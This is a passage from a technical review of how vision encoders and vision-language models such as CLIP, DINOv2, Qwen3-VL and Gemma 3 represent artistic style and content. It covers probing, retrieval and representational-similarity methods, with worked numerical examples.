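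CLAP raised CLIP's average object recognition accuracy across four collections from 77.4% to 79.9% when the prompt was only the class name. A version trained with image augmentations scored 76.1%, below the original CLIP. CLAP also made the results less dependent on wording, shrinking the average gap between the best and worst of three prompts from 2.7 to 1.1 percentage points. Classifiers trained on one labelled image per class improved by 10 points on PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, but by only 1.5 points on DomainNet.

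These gains are weak evidence that CLAP removed artistic style from the image vectors. The largest improvement with the class-name prompt, from 76.4% to 82.6%, came on VLCS, which contains only photographs. Adding "a photo of a" to the prompt raised the original CLIP's accuracy to 82.4% on the same images, so much of CLAP's advantage there seems to come from making the model less sensitive to the prompt's wording. The experiments measured only how well the model named objects. A direct test would train a probe to predict an image's medium from its vector before and after CLAP.

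CLAP also defines style broadly. It treats "red" in "red car" as style, although the colour of a car is usually part of what a picture shows. Because the network learned only from text, it had no direct training on visual differences that the template doesn't name, such as the difference between two kinds of hatching.

### StyleDecoupler: subtracting one encoder from another

In *StyleDecoupler*, Jia, Zhang and Zhou (2026) tried to keep style and remove content. They assumed that CLIP's vectors contain both, while DINOv2's contain mainly content because its training suppresses stylistic variation. Subtracting what DINOv2 represents from what CLIP represents should then leave style.

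DINOv2 and CLIP use different vector spaces, so Jia and colleagues first aligned DINOv2 with CLIP by training it further on captioned images from the CC3M collection (the paper gives 500,000 pairs in one place and 2,000,000 in another). One part of the loss kept the new DINOv2's output close to a teacher network's, and the other pulled it towards CLIP's vector for the caption.

GPT-4o then wrote two descriptions of each artwork, one of its style and one of its content. The method adds CLIP's vector for the style description to CLIP's image vector and rescales the sum to length 1, which gives $s_r$. It adds the vector for the content description to the aligned DINOv2 vector in the same way to get $c_r$. The final style vector is

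$$s_{pure} = \text{Norm}\left(s_r - \alpha\,\frac{s_r \cdot c_r}{|c_r|^2}\,c_r\right), \qquad \alpha = \max(0,\ 1 - \text{sim}(s_r, c_r))$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this would remove everything in $s_r$ that points along $c_r$. But $\alpha$ is smaller when the two vectors are similar, so some of the natural correlation between style and content remains.

For example, let $c_r = (1, 0)$ and $s_r = (0.6, 0.8)$. Their similarity is 0.6, so $\alpha$ is 0.4 and the method subtracts $0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.24$ from the first component of $s_r$. The result is $(0.36, 0.8)$, or about $(0.41, 0.91)$ after rescaling, so the similarity to the content vector falls from 0.6 to 0.41. If the similarity had started at 0.9, the method would have subtracted only 0.09. "Pure" is therefore too strong, because the method reduces one content direction per image, and the proportional reduction is smallest where style and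 content overlap most.

Jia and colleagues built WeART, a set of more than 280,000 artworks in 152 styles by 1,556 artists, to test the method beyond the usual Western collections. It contains more Chinese painting, digital art and children's illustration than WikiArt, and only 3% of its artists also appear in WikiArt. The main test is retrieval, which uses the similarity between vectors to find a match for a given artwork. The scores below are mAP@1, the percentage of queries for which the top result is a match. CSD is the style-similarity network that *Borrow the Style, Follow the Prompt* used as a filter, and MoCo v3 is another self-supervised encoder.

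| Model | WikiArt | WeART | Chinese art in WeART |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 40.0 | 36.4 | 33.1 |
| MoCo v3 | 45.8 | 37.3 | 33.6 |
| CLIP | 58.4 | 66.8 | 52.5 |
| CSD | 63.1 | 60.2 | 37.8 |
| StyleDecoupler with CLIP | 63.6 | 70.3 | 63.9 |

StyleDecoupler barely beats CSD on WikiArt but beats it by much more on WeART, especially on Chinese art. Fine-tuned CLIP shows a similar pattern, scoring 64.0 on WikiArt and 63.7 on WeART, so specialised training seems to transfer poorly to unfamiliar art.

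Part of the improvement comes from GPT-4o's descriptions. On WikiArt, adding text to CLIP's image vectors raised the score from 58.4 to 62.1, and adding the aligned DINOv2 raised it to 63.6. On WeART, the same two steps gave 68.5 and then 70.3. Without text, the DINOv2 reference improved on plain CLIP by 2.4 points on WikiArt and 0.4 on WeART. Subtraction helps modestly, but without the alignment, DINOv2 made the results worse than plain CLIP's.

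### Hidden style and deleted style

The low retrieval scores for DINOv2 and MoCo v3 fit StyleDecoupler's premise, but differences in training data could also explain them. MoCo v3 trained on ImageNet, which is mostly photographs, while CLIP trained on web images with captions that could name artists and movements. DINOv2 also found a match for 40% of the WikiArt queries in a pool of 63,748 images, far more than random picks would, so its vectors must contain some information about style or about subjects associated with it.

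Retrieval can also miss style that is present. For example, an encoder might describe each picture with two numbers, the first for content and the second for style. Suppose it gives an engraved guitar (10, 1), a photographed guitar (10, 0), an engraved cat (0, 1) and a photographed cat (0, 0). Style has a much smaller scale than content, so the nearest neighbour of each engraving is the photograph of the same object, and style retrieval scores 0%. A linear probe that uses only the second number still identifies the medium every time.

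Von Kügelgen and colleagues found both outcomes using rendered scenes. Contrastive methods often train an encoder with an extra projection layer, which users then discard, taking the vectors from the layer before it. When the training pairs differed in position, the final output contained no information about where the spotlight was ($R^2$ = 0.00), but the layer before the projection did ($R^2$ = 0.59). When training used colour distortion, the background's hue was missing from both layers ($R^2$ = 0.01 in each). The earlier layer had 100 numbers and the output only eight, which may account for some of the recovered information. The network was also small and the scenes synthetic, so the result shows that an earlier layer can keep information missing from the output, but not how much this happens in DINOv2.

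StyleDecoupler could work even if DINOv2's vectors contain some style. If style makes up only a small part of them, subtracting them from CLIP's removes mostly content, even though a probe could still read the style. The alignment step may also add some style to the DINOv2 reference, because it pulls DINOv2 towards captions that can mention a sketch or a painting. The improvement in retrieval therefore supports the relative claim that content dominates DINOv2's vectors more than CLIP's. Testing whether style is absent requires a method that can detect a small style component, such as a learned style subspace or the linear probes that researchers have trained on the self-supervised encoders DINOv3 and MAE.

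## What can be read from each layer of the vision encoder

To find out what an encoder's vectors contain, researchers freeze the network, run images through it and record the vectors after each layer. They can then search for nearest neighbours, train linear probes, or compare how the vectors are arranged in different layers or models. These methods measure different things, and they can give very different results for style. On one set of stylised images, nearest-neighbour search found the right style less than 1% of the time, while a linear probe identified it about 88% of the time.

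### Searching, probing and comparing

Nearest-neighbour retrieval uses the vectors as they are. For each image, the researcher looks for the other image whose vector has the highest cosine similarity:

$$\cos(h_i, h_j) = \frac{h_i \cdot h_j}{\lVert h_i \rVert\, \lVert h_j \rVert}$$

Recall@1 is the share of images whose nearest neighbour has the same label. The label can be the style or the content, so the same search gives a score for each. Large components of the vectors contribute more to the cosine similarity than small ones, so retrieval measures which property dominates the distances between images.

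A linear probe can ignore most of the vector. In its simplest form, it has a weight vector $w_k$ and an offset $b_k$ for each class $k$, and it predicts the class with the highest score:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_k\,(w_k \cdot h + b_k)$$

The researcher fits the probe's weights on labelled images and counts correct predictions on new ones. High accuracy means a weighted sum of the vector's numbers can recover the label, even if the relevant component is tiny. *Probing the Equivariance of Image Embeddings* used small probes this way to predict which transformation an image had undergone, with neural style transfer among the options.

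Representational similarity needs no labels. It measures whether two layers, or two models, arrange the same images in a similar way. A common measure is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). After subtracting the average vector in each space, the researcher makes a table $K$ of the dot products between all pairs of images in one space, and a table $L$ for the other:

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\text{tr}(KL)}{\sqrt{\text{tr}(KK)\,\text{tr}(LL)}}$$

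The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two tables. The score is 1 if the tables have the same pattern, even at different scales, and 0 if the patterns have nothing in common. A high score indicates that two layers are alike but not what they represent.

### Checking that a probe has not memorised the answers

Probes on long vectors can fit meaningless labels. If 769 vectors of 768 numbers lie in general position, a linear classifier can split them into any two groups, even random ones. Accuracy on the training images is therefore useless as evidence, and testing on new images doesn't always solve the problem.

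Suppose a stylised set uses 100 paintings as style sources and the probe has to classify each image into one of ten art movements. If every painting appears in both the training and test images, the probe could learn to recognise each painting and associate it with a movement, without learning anything that the paintings of a movement have in common.

A control task can show whether a probe might be succeeding by memorising paintings. The researcher randomly assigns each painting to one of ten invented movements, gives every image made from that painting the same label, and trains the same kind of probe on these labels. The invented movements have no visual basis, so the probe can predict them only by memorising paintings. If probes score 95% on the real movements and 90% on the invented ones, most of the success on the real movements could be memorisation. A score of 15% on the invented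 ones, where chance is 10%, would rule that out.

Another option is to test the probe on classes it has never seen. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) did this with probes for the typical colours of objects, on every layer of five frozen encoders. A probe trained on yellow bananas could answer "yellow" for a new banana just by recognising the fruit, so the experiment put all images of an object class in either the training set or the test set. It also compared the results with always guessing the most common colour. Accuracy fell when the images no longer showed the colour, which suggests that the probes were partly reading visible colour.

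### A million stylised images

*Probing vision transformers across abstraction and style*, a set of web notes for a University of Toronto poster, reports the most direct test of style in a vision encoder. The test used the million AdaIN images described earlier, which combine each of 1,000 photographs with each of 1,000 paintings. The photographs show 100 kinds of object, ten photographs of each.

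The study compared five encoders with the same architecture, ViT-B/16, which has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. They differ in training:

- The supervised encoder learned from labelled photographs.
- CLIP learned from captions.
- BEiT3 learned to fill in masked parts of images and text.
- DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, learned from images alone.
- MAE learned to reconstruct masked patches of images.

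At each layer, the study took the CLS token's vector $h$ and trained two separate probes, one for content and one for style. Each probe is a matrix $W$ that turns the 768 numbers into 256, followed by rescaling to length 1:

$$z = \frac{Wh}{\lVert Wh \rVert}$$

These probes output new vectors rather than class labels. The study then ran the same nearest-neighbour search on these vectors as on the raw ones.

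Training used batches of 512 images, with 16 images from each of 32 classes. For the style probe, each image therefore had 15 partners from the same painting and 496 images from other paintings. The loss treats every pair as a separate yes-or-no decision. With $p$ as the probability that the probe assigns to "same style", calculated from the cosine of the two vectors, the losses are

$$\ell_{\text{same}} = -0.75\,(1-p)\log p, \qquad \ell_{\text{different}} = -0.25\,p\log(1-p)$$

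The factors $(1-p)$ and $p$ reduce the weight of pairs that the probe already gets right. A same-style pair with $p = 0.2$ contributes about 120 times as much as one with $p = 0.9$. The study averages the two kinds of pair separately, so the far more numerous different-style pairs don't outweigh the same-style pairs. Correcting for the imbalance a second time made the content probe collapse all the images into a few tight clusters.

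The University of Toronto study held out test material in two ways. One split reserved two of the ten photographs of each object, and the other reserved 20% of the paintings, which gives 200 new styles. If the search covers only images in those styles, a randomly chosen neighbour has the right style about 0.5% of the time. If it covers all 1,000 styles, that falls to about 0.1%.

In the late layers of all five encoders, the raw vectors gave a style Recall@1 below 1%, close to chance. The 256-number style probe reached about 88%, roughly 176 times the 0.5% chance level for 200 styles. The notes list no encoder or layer for the 88%, so it can't be assumed to be CLIP's score or an average over the five.

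The style split contains new paintings, so the probe can't have succeeded by memorising the ones it trained on. But the notes describe the two splits separately, so the photographs in the style test may also have been in the training set. The probe could then have learned to cancel the content of those particular photographs. Holding out photographs and paintings together would test for this.

Style is also defined narrowly here, as a single painting, so two seascapes by the same Impressionist count as different styles. But AdaIN copies a painting's channel statistics onto every photograph, so the probe only has to recognise the repeated palette and texture. Comparing the images by average colour alone would be a useful baseline. If that also gave a high score, most of the 88% could reflect palette rather than brushwork or line.

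### Why search can miss style that a probe can read

As an earlier example showed, nearest-neighbour search can miss style when content has a larger scale. A similar example with cosine similarity shows how the score depends on the sizes of the two components. Suppose an encoder represents each image as

$$h = 3c + s$$

where $c$ is a direction of length 1 for the content and $s$ is a direction of length 1 for the style. All the content and style directions are at right angles to one another. Every vector then has squared length $9 + 1 = 10$.

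If the query is an engraved guitar, a photographed guitar has the same $c$ but a different $s$, so the dot product is 9 and the cosine is 0.9. An engraved cat has the same $s$ but a different $c$, so the dot product is 1 and the cosine is 0.1. A photographed cat shares neither $c$ nor $s$ with the query, so both values are 0. The photographed guitar is the nearest neighbour, and style Recall@1 is 0% even though every vector contains the style exactly. A probe that keeps only the style directions gives the two engravings a cosine of 1.

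With content of size $a$ and style of size $b$, the two cosines are

$$\frac{a^2}{a^2+b^2} \quad\text{for the same content,} \qquad \frac{b^2}{a^2+b^2} \quad\text{for the same style.}$$

If $b$ grows from just below $a$ to just above it, style Recall@1 jumps from 0% to 100%, although the amount of style in the vectors has hardly changed. With real vectors, which are noisier, the score would change more gradually but would still depend on the relative sizes of the two components.

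The design of the Toronto set makes this effect especially strong. Each photograph appears once in each of the 200 held-out styles, so a query has up to 199 competitors with the same content and the wrong style. An encoder that always ranked matching content first would score 0%, below chance. The raw score of under 1% therefore doesn't measure how much style the vectors contain.

Search with raw vectors does better on a different crossed set, the *SCFlow* images. *Contrastive-Augmented Flow Matching for Style-Content Disentanglement* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used these images and tested raw vectors from CLIP, DINOv2 and ALIGN, another contrastive model, on 3,000 new photographs. The set has 51 named styles, so chance for style is about 2%.

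| Encoder | Neighbour has the same content | Neighbour has the same style |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 70.2% | 27.4% |
| ALIGN | 68.6% | 38.8% |
| CLIP | 58.9% | 39.6% |

Content is still easier to read than style in every encoder, but style can be read far above chance. Named styles such as sumi-e, a form of ink painting, probably change a picture more than the statistics of one painting do, and there are fewer of them to tell apart. The CLIP model is also larger than the one in the Toronto study. These experiments don't show which difference matters most.

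The gap between the encoders fits earlier evidence that content dominates DINOv2's vectors more than CLIP's. *Harnessing Self-Supervised Features for Art Classification* (2026) reports that, on real art, nearest-neighbour classification beat the paper's baseline on every style measure with CLIP but not with DINO.

Li and colleagues also compared CLIP's image vectors with text descriptions of the 51 styles. This method identified the right style 68.4% of the time, compared with 39.6% for matching to the nearest image. A style caption works like a linear probe specified in words. In the example above, the caption vector for "engraving" would point roughly along $s$. The guitar adds nothing to that caption's score or to any other style's, so the large content component no longer affects which style scores highest.

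The claim that content dominates CLIP depends on how it is measured. *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?* (2025) concludes that CLIP prioritizes objects, scenes and composition over brushwork and palette. In one of its examples, a Post-Impressionist painting had a similarity of 0.167 to the caption for its own style and 0.171 to the caption for academic art, so the wrong style scored higher by only 0.004.

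But when Li and colleagues clustered CLIP's vectors, the clusters matched style better than content, scoring 0.58 for style and 0.37 for content on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. DINOv2's clusters scored 0.15 for style and 0.62 for content. In CLIP, an image's closest neighbour is thus more likely to show the same content, while larger groupings follow style more closely.

### Content that remains in the style probe

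In the University of Toronto study, when the style probe's nearest neighbour came from the wrong painting, it often showed the same kind of object as the query. This became more common in deeper layers and with larger probes. With 100 object classes, a random wrong neighbour would share the query's class only about 1% of the time. The study interprets this pattern as leakage, meaning that the probe's output still contains information about content.

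An extension of the example shows how such mistakes arise. Suppose the probe keeps style at size 1 and shrinks content from 3 to 0.4, and two of the paintings are so alike that their style directions have a cosine of 0.9. Every output has squared length $1 + 0.16 = 1.16$. The similarities to the query are then:

| Candidate | Similarity to the query |
|---|---|
| Right painting, different object | $1/1.16 = 0.86$ |
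| Similar wrong painting, same object | $(0.9 + 0.16)/1.16 = 0.91$ |
| Similar wrong painting, different object | $0.9/1.16 = 0.78$ |

The wrong painting scores higher, but only when it shows the same object. If the probe reduced content to 0.3, the right painting would score 0.92 and the wrong one 0.91. So when two styles are hard to tell apart, a little remaining content can determine which painting scores higher.

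The trend is harder to interpret because it concerns the share of mistakes that stay within the object class, which can rise even as the number of such mistakes falls. For example, a weak probe might make 600 mistakes, with 60 (10%) staying within the class, while a stronger probe might make 120, with 48 (40%) staying within it. Larger probes did retrieve style better overall, so some of the trend may come from their avoiding the easier mistakes.

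Style also seems to leak into the content probe. The notes show 30 mistakes by DINOv3's content probe, and in 21 of them the wrong neighbour has the query's style. In one, an apple retrieves a lemon in the same style. These are selected examples, so 21 out of 30 isn't an estimate of the rate, but they show that style can still affect the output of a probe trained to ignore it.

The 88% result is good evidence that style can be decoded from these encoders, but weaker evidence that it can be separated from content, because the style probe's output still contains some information about content.

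### Low-level features first, objects later

The Toronto result concerns style in stylised images, mostly at late layers. The best evidence for the order in which information appears across layers comes from ordinary photographs. In *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, Mahaut and Baroni (2026) compared four large models: the convolutional network ConvNeXt and the transformers ViT, DINOv2 and iGPT. ConvNeXt and ViT learned to classify labelled photographs, DINOv2 learned from images without labels, and iGPT learned to predict an image's next pixel.

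They measured similarity between layers with information imbalance, which compares neighbourhoods:

$$\Delta(A \to B) = \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i$$

Here $r_i$ is the rank in space $B$ of image $i$'s nearest neighbour in space $A$. The formula averages these ranks over all $N$ images and multiplies the average by $2/N$. With 10,000 images, an average rank of 500 gives a value of 0.1, while unrelated spaces give an average rank of about 5,000 and a value of about 1. Unlike CKA, the measure is asymmetric, so $A$ may predict the neighbours in $B$ better than $B$ predicts those in $A$.

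Layers at similar relative depths usually predicted each other best, even in different models. The main exception was iGPT, whose layers all resembled one another and the early layers of the other models.

To find out what the layers represented, Mahaut and Baroni measured the edge density, colour warmth and texture complexity of 2,000 photographs. They took the 100 highest, 100 middle and 100 lowest images for each property, making nine groups. They then counted how many of an image's ten nearest neighbours shared at least one group with it. If the images were arranged at random, 15.2% of neighbours would do so.

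The figure was above 48% in the early layers of every model. It fell considerably in the later layers of ViT and ConvNeXt but stayed high in DINOv2 and iGPT. In deeper layers, neighbours more often showed things that people called by the same names, except in iGPT, where this agreement was low throughout and highest in the middle layers. DINOv2's late layers had both strong agreement on names and strong similarity in low-level features.

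For example, the neighbours of a photograph of a dog on a lawn shared its green background in the early layers. In the middle layers, they were four-legged mammals, often in the same position as the dog. In the late layers of ViT, DINOv2 and ConvNeXt, the neighbours were all dogs, often of the same breed. DINOv2's late neighbours still stood on grass of similar texture, while some of ConvNeXt's were on logs or wooden floorboards.

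The lawn also shows why these features aren't the same as artistic style. The grass is part of the photograph's content, and its colour and texture come with it, so a model could preserve the similarity in colour by representing the lawn. This may help explain why DINOv2 keeps low-level similarity in photographs but retrieves styles poorly, since the same lawn can be green, grey or purple in different styles. Mahaut and Baroni note that capacity may contribute to the difference, along with training, because DINOv2 was more than three times the size of ViT in this comparison.

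Mahaut and Baroni's neighbourhood measurements don't establish their conclusion that the classifiers discard low-level information in their final layers. Suppose an early layer represents an image as $c + 3s$ and a late layer represents it as $3c + s$, where $c$ is the content component and $s$ is the style component. The image's nearest neighbours change from images in the same style to images with the same content, but no style information has been lost. For two objects in two styles, the CKA between these layers is only 0.22, although a linear map can convert either layer into the other exactly. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so content could come to dominate just because later layers add more of it. Probing every layer for colour or texture would distinguish this from actual removal.

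*Lab Note* (2026), a short personal research report, trained linear probes for object labels on the CLS token at different layers and found that object information also builds up steadily with depth. It then shuffled the CLS tokens between the images in a batch at a chosen layer and ran the remaining layers. Each image then has the wrong token, so accuracy should drop if the later layers depend on the information in it. The report concludes that the network doesn't use the early label information. The later layers can gather it again from the patches, which the shuffle leaves intact. The same could be true of style, in which case a successful style probe on an early CLS token wouldn't show that the encoder uses that information.

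The layer with the best probe score can also mislead when the images are unfamiliar to the encoder. *Layer by layer, module by module* tested linear probes throughout vision transformers and found that deep layers perform worse mainly when the test images differ from those used in training. Woodcuts and Cubist paintings differ a lot from photographs, so a probe may read them best from a middle layer for this reason, even if the encoder doesn't handle style there.

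### What survives a change of appearance

A complementary approach is to alter the images and see what changes in the representation. He, Trott and Khosla (2025) did this in *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, using vision and language models trained separately. They passed 1,000 photographs through the vision model DINOv2 and the matching captions through the language models BLOOM and OpenLLaMA, then measured how well one set of vectors predicted the other.

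They used ridge regression, which finds a matrix $W$ that turns one set of vectors, $X$, into an approximation of the other, $Y$:

$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_W\ \lVert XW - Y \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$$

The second term penalises large weights, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The score is the average correlation between predicted and actual values on held-out images. It was low in the early layers and highest in the middle to late layers of both kinds of model. Since the models had no training in common, He and colleagues attribute the agreement to shared meaning.

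They then changed the photographs in four ways. To alter appearance, they converted the picture to greyscale or rotated it by 15 degrees. To remove content, they kept only the foreground objects or only the background. The table gives each change's t-statistic, the average drop in alignment relative to its variation across eight pairs of models. Negative values mean alignment rose.

| Change to the photograph | Predicting image vectors from text | Predicting text vectors from images |
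|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | −0.8 | −1.3 |
| Rotation by 15 degrees | −1.8 | −3.1 |
| Only foreground objects left | 3.4 | 7.3 |
| Only background left | 10.1 | 11.7 |

Removing the objects or the background reduced alignment, but neither appearance change did. The greyscale result varied somewhat by language model, with a small but statistically significant drop for Qwen, Phi-3 and SmolLM. He et al. suggest that these models respond more to colour words in the captions. When they repeated the main analysis with CKA, only the drop from removing the objects remained significant.

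These appearance changes are mild. A greyscale photograph keeps its outlines, shading, texture and perspective, and rotation isn't really a change of style. An engraving replaces shading with lines, and a Cubist painting breaks up the outlines too. He et al. list artistic renderings among the image types that still need testing.

The measure would also completely miss a change that adds the same vector to every image's representation, as greyscale conversion might. Before fitting a regression for each pair of representations, He and colleagues standardise the features, which subtracts anything that all the images share. The alignment score would therefore stay the same however large the added vector was. The result shows that the relations between pictures with different content survive greyscale conversion, but not that the encoder ignores colour.

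Line drawings are a harder test. In the University of Toronto's *Visual abstraction and neural representations*, an image generator turned 475 photographs of scenes into drawings, with nine steps from pure line drawing back to the photograph. The study then searched for neighbours using frozen encoders. For the line drawings, the nearest neighbour showed the same category of scene this often:

| Encoder | Training | Same category |
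|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 97.9% |
| SigLIP | Images and captions | 93.5% |
| BEiT3 | Masked images and text | 80.2% |
| Supervised | Labelled photographs | 60.8% |
| MAE | Reconstructing masked patches | 25.5% |

Finding the same scene, and not just the same category, was harder. DINOv3 managed it 59.8% of the time and MAE 0.4%.

All five encoders have the same architecture, so the large differences must come from their training methods and training data. The table can't separate those two causes, since DINOv3 was also trained on a very large collection of images. MAE's low score doesn't show that its vectors lack information about the scene. Nearest-neighbour search could miss that information, just as it missed style in all five encoders of the probing study, and a linear probe might recover it. The drawings are also easier for the encoders than most human sketches, because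 the generator started from the edges of the photograph and kept the contours roughly in place.

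## What happens to style in the language decoder

In a generative model, the encoder's patch vectors pass through the projector into the language decoder, which generates text from them. The question determines which information in the vectors is relevant. If the vectors encode the style of an engraving, that information might reach the answer, remain unused at the image positions, or be outweighed by information about content.

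### Where to measure

Researchers record the decoder's vectors at the image positions, at the prompt's word positions, or at the last position of the prompt, where the model predicts the first word of its answer. The vectors at the image positions start from the encoder's output. Those at the word positions mix the meaning of the words with information that attention has copied from the image. The vector at the last position increasingly reflects the upcoming answer.

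If a user shows LLaVA-1.5 an engraving of a guitar and asks which instrument it is, the hatching may still be readable at the image positions in the final layer, because nothing forces the decoder to remove it. Only "guitar" has to be predicted at the last position, so a probe for the medium could succeed at the image positions and fail there. A researcher who measured just one of them would miss this difference. If the user asked about the technique instead, the probe might succeed at the last position too. The vectors at the image positions would stay the same, since LLaVA-1.5 puts the image before the question.

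A prompt also has many positions, and researchers often average over a group of them:

$$\bar{h}^l_T = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i \in T} h^l_i$$

Here $T$ is the group, such as all the text positions, and $h^l_i$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$. If only one of 20 text positions carries the style, averaging divides its contribution by 20. A nearest-neighbour search would probably miss the style, but a linear probe might still find it.

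### The claim that content grows at style's expense

The study closest to this question is *Interpreting style–content parsing in vision–language models* (2025) by Fan Cheng and Xin Jing, which CogInterp's *Accepted Papers* lists as a NeurIPS 2025 workshop poster. According to its abstract, Cheng and Jing adapted tools from neuroscience to examine one large vision-language model. The vision encoder strongly preserved style while making content progressively more distinct. The language pathway then amplified content at the expense of style. Prompts could modestly shift this balance, but content remained dominant in the deeper layers.

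The abstract doesn't identify the model or the images, and it includes no numbers, so the size of the "modest" shift is unknown. It also doesn't specify which positions were measured. If they were image positions that precede the prompt, the prompt could not have changed the measurements.

The abstract is consistent with two meanings of "at the expense of style". The decoder may lose information about style, so that no probe can recover it. Or content may take up more of the vector. That would lower distance-based scores for style, but a linear probe could still read style, as it can in the encoder.

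### Colour and lighting reach the text tokens

Ryu and Yanaka (2026), in *What Do Vision-Language Models Encode for Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment?*, provide the missing kind of evidence for some visual properties related to style. They used AADB, a collection of photographs rated on 11 attributes, including vivid colour, colour harmony, lighting, depth of field and symmetry. They prompted Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3, each in several sizes, with "Assess the aesthetics of this image."

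At every layer, Ryu and Yanaka averaged the vectors separately over the encoder's positions, the decoder's image tokens and the decoder's text tokens. They also recorded the last text token's vector. They then used ridge regression to predict each rating from the vectors. The scores are Spearman correlations on new photographs, where 1 means the predictions rank the photographs in the same order as the ratings and 0 means the two rankings are unrelated. The table gives the best layer's score for five of the attributes.

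| Model and attribute | Encoder | Image tokens | Text tokens | Last text token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 2B, vivid colour | 0.717 | 0.710 | 0.686 | 0.680 |
| Qwen3-VL 2B, colour harmony | 0.516 | 0.517 | 0.516 | 0.511 |
| Qwen3-VL 2B, lighting | 0.488 | 0.470 | 0.509 | 0.483 |
| Qwen3-VL 2B, content | 0.621 | 0.635 | 0.633 | 0.629 |
| Qwen3-VL 2B, object | 0.709 | 0.716 | 0.722 | 0.711 |
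| Gemma 3 4B, vivid colour | 0.698 | 0.668 | 0.671 | 0.670 |
| Gemma 3 4B, colour harmony | 0.502 | 0.478 | 0.493 | 0.493 |
| Gemma 3 4B, lighting | 0.474 | 0.423 | 0.452 | 0.442 |
| Gemma 3 4B, content | 0.579 | 0.600 | 0.621 | 0.612 |
| Gemma 3 4B, object | 0.685 | 0.695 | 0.706 | 0.705 |

Information about colour and lighting reaches the text tokens, even the last one. At least for these properties and models, the scores rule out the strongest reading of the suppression claim, that the decoder erases everything except the identity of objects.

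The weaker reading remains possible. In Gemma 3 4B, the scores for content and object rise between the encoder and the text tokens, while those for vivid colour and lighting fall, which is the direction Cheng and Jing describe. But the changes are at most 0.042, and in Qwen3-VL 2B the lighting score rises. Each score is also the best of many layers, which makes small differences hard to trust and could hide a decline in the last few layers. However, Ryu and Yanaka's layer-by-layer curves for the text tokens of Qwen3-VL 2B do not drop substantially.

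The regression can also miss changes that a distance measure would detect. Ryu and Yanaka rescaled every number in the vectors to the same variance before fitting, so shrinking one component uniformly relative to another might not change the score. Their finding that colour remains readable is therefore compatible with Cheng and Jing's claim about the balance between style and content.

The attributes are an imperfect measure of style. AADB's content score rates how interesting the subject is, and a sunset scores high for vivid colour because of what it shows. To check what the probes relied on, Ryu and Yanaka converted the photographs to greyscale or bent them geometrically. Greyscale sharply reduced the score for vivid colour but barely affected the score for object, and bending did the opposite. The probes therefore used different visual evidence for the two attributes. But nobody varied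 the attributes independently of subject, so these results show that the attributes can be decoded, not that they can be separated from content.

How content information reaches the text tokens depends on the architecture. In Gemma 3 4B, the content score at the text tokens rises through the early and middle decoder layers, as attention moves information out of the image tokens. In Qwen3-VL 2B, the score is about equal at image and text tokens throughout the decoder. Ryu and Yanaka suggest that DeepStack causes this difference. DeepStack feeds vectors from several encoder layers into Qwen3-VL's decoder, whereas Gemma 3 passes on only the encoder's final output.

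Ryu and Yanaka also compared their models with DINOv3, which scored lower on nearly every attribute. Most of the gap seems to arise in the encoder, though they took it as a sign that the decoder plays an important part. For the overall aesthetic score, the smaller DINOv3 reached 0.636, Qwen3-VL 2B's encoder 0.706, and its text tokens 0.725.

### Information that the answer leaves out

Text tokens can contain visual information that has nothing to do with the question. When Ryu and Yanaka replaced their prompt with "Describe the weather today in one sentence", the score for vivid colour went from 0.686 to 0.688, and the score for lighting from 0.509 to 0.491. The decoder seems to copy such properties into the text positions routinely, so their presence there is not evidence that the answer depends on them.

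Style can influence an answer even when the question is about something else. In *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad*, Ide, Yamada and colleagues (2026) changed the colour and contrast of words in pictures of text but kept the wording the same. They report that colour biased the models' analysis of the text, and that this bias correlates with changes in the vision encoder's vectors. This correlation doesn't establish how colour affected the output.

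For art, there is a large gap between what the vectors contain and what the model writes. Ryu and Yanaka used ratings by 200 people from LAPIS, a collection of individually rated artworks, and asked Qwen3-VL 2B to score the pictures from 1 to 5. Its written scores correlated with each person's ratings at only 0.098 on average. A regression on its text tokens at layer 15, trained on general ratings of 100 artworks, reached 0.418. Training on the person's own ratings instead raised this to 0.568. The regression had the advantage of 100 rated examples, but the written scores still reached only 0.142 when the prompt included ten rated examples.

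Ryu and Yanaka then used probes to reduce the vectors to scores for the 11 AADB attributes, and predicted a person's taste from those scores. For photographs, this lowered the correlation only slightly, from 0.604 to 0.585. For artworks, it fell from 0.568 to 0.480. They conclude that taste in art depends on further properties that the vectors contain but the 11 attributes miss. Alternatively, the probes may have estimated the attributes of paintings poorly because they were trained on photographs.

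For photographs, the text tokens gave better predictions than the image tokens or the encoder in both model families, but this pattern did not hold for artworks. In Qwen3-VL, the image tokens gave better predictions for artworks than the text tokens at every layer, and the final encoder layer of the 2B model did better than both, at 0.595. In Gemma 3 4B, however, the encoder scored 0.537 on artworks, below the text tokens' 0.568. Ryu and Yanaka suspect that the training data contain plenty of written criticism of photographs and little of art, so the models have learned to move aesthetic information into text tokens mainly for photographs. If so, the apparent suppression of artistic style at the text tokens could partly be a failure to copy it there.

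### From classes to answer letters

A measurement near the end of the decoder may detect neither style nor content. In *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*, Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026) followed the last prompt token through LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B and InternVL2-8B. They turned seven image classification datasets into ten-option multiple-choice questions and shuffled the letters, so "dog" might be option A for one picture and option B for the next.

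Label overlap, measured at each layer, is the average share of a vector's nearest neighbours that belong to the same class. It rose through the early layers and peaked at about 0.9 near the middle of each network, in layer 12 for LLaVA, layer 16 for InternVL2 and layer 20 for OneVision. Later it fell below 0.4, because the neighbours had regrouped around the letter of the correct answer. For example, the vectors for two dogs are close together in the middle layers whatever their letters, but towards the end the vector for a dog whose answer is A moves closer to the vector for a cat whose answer is also A.

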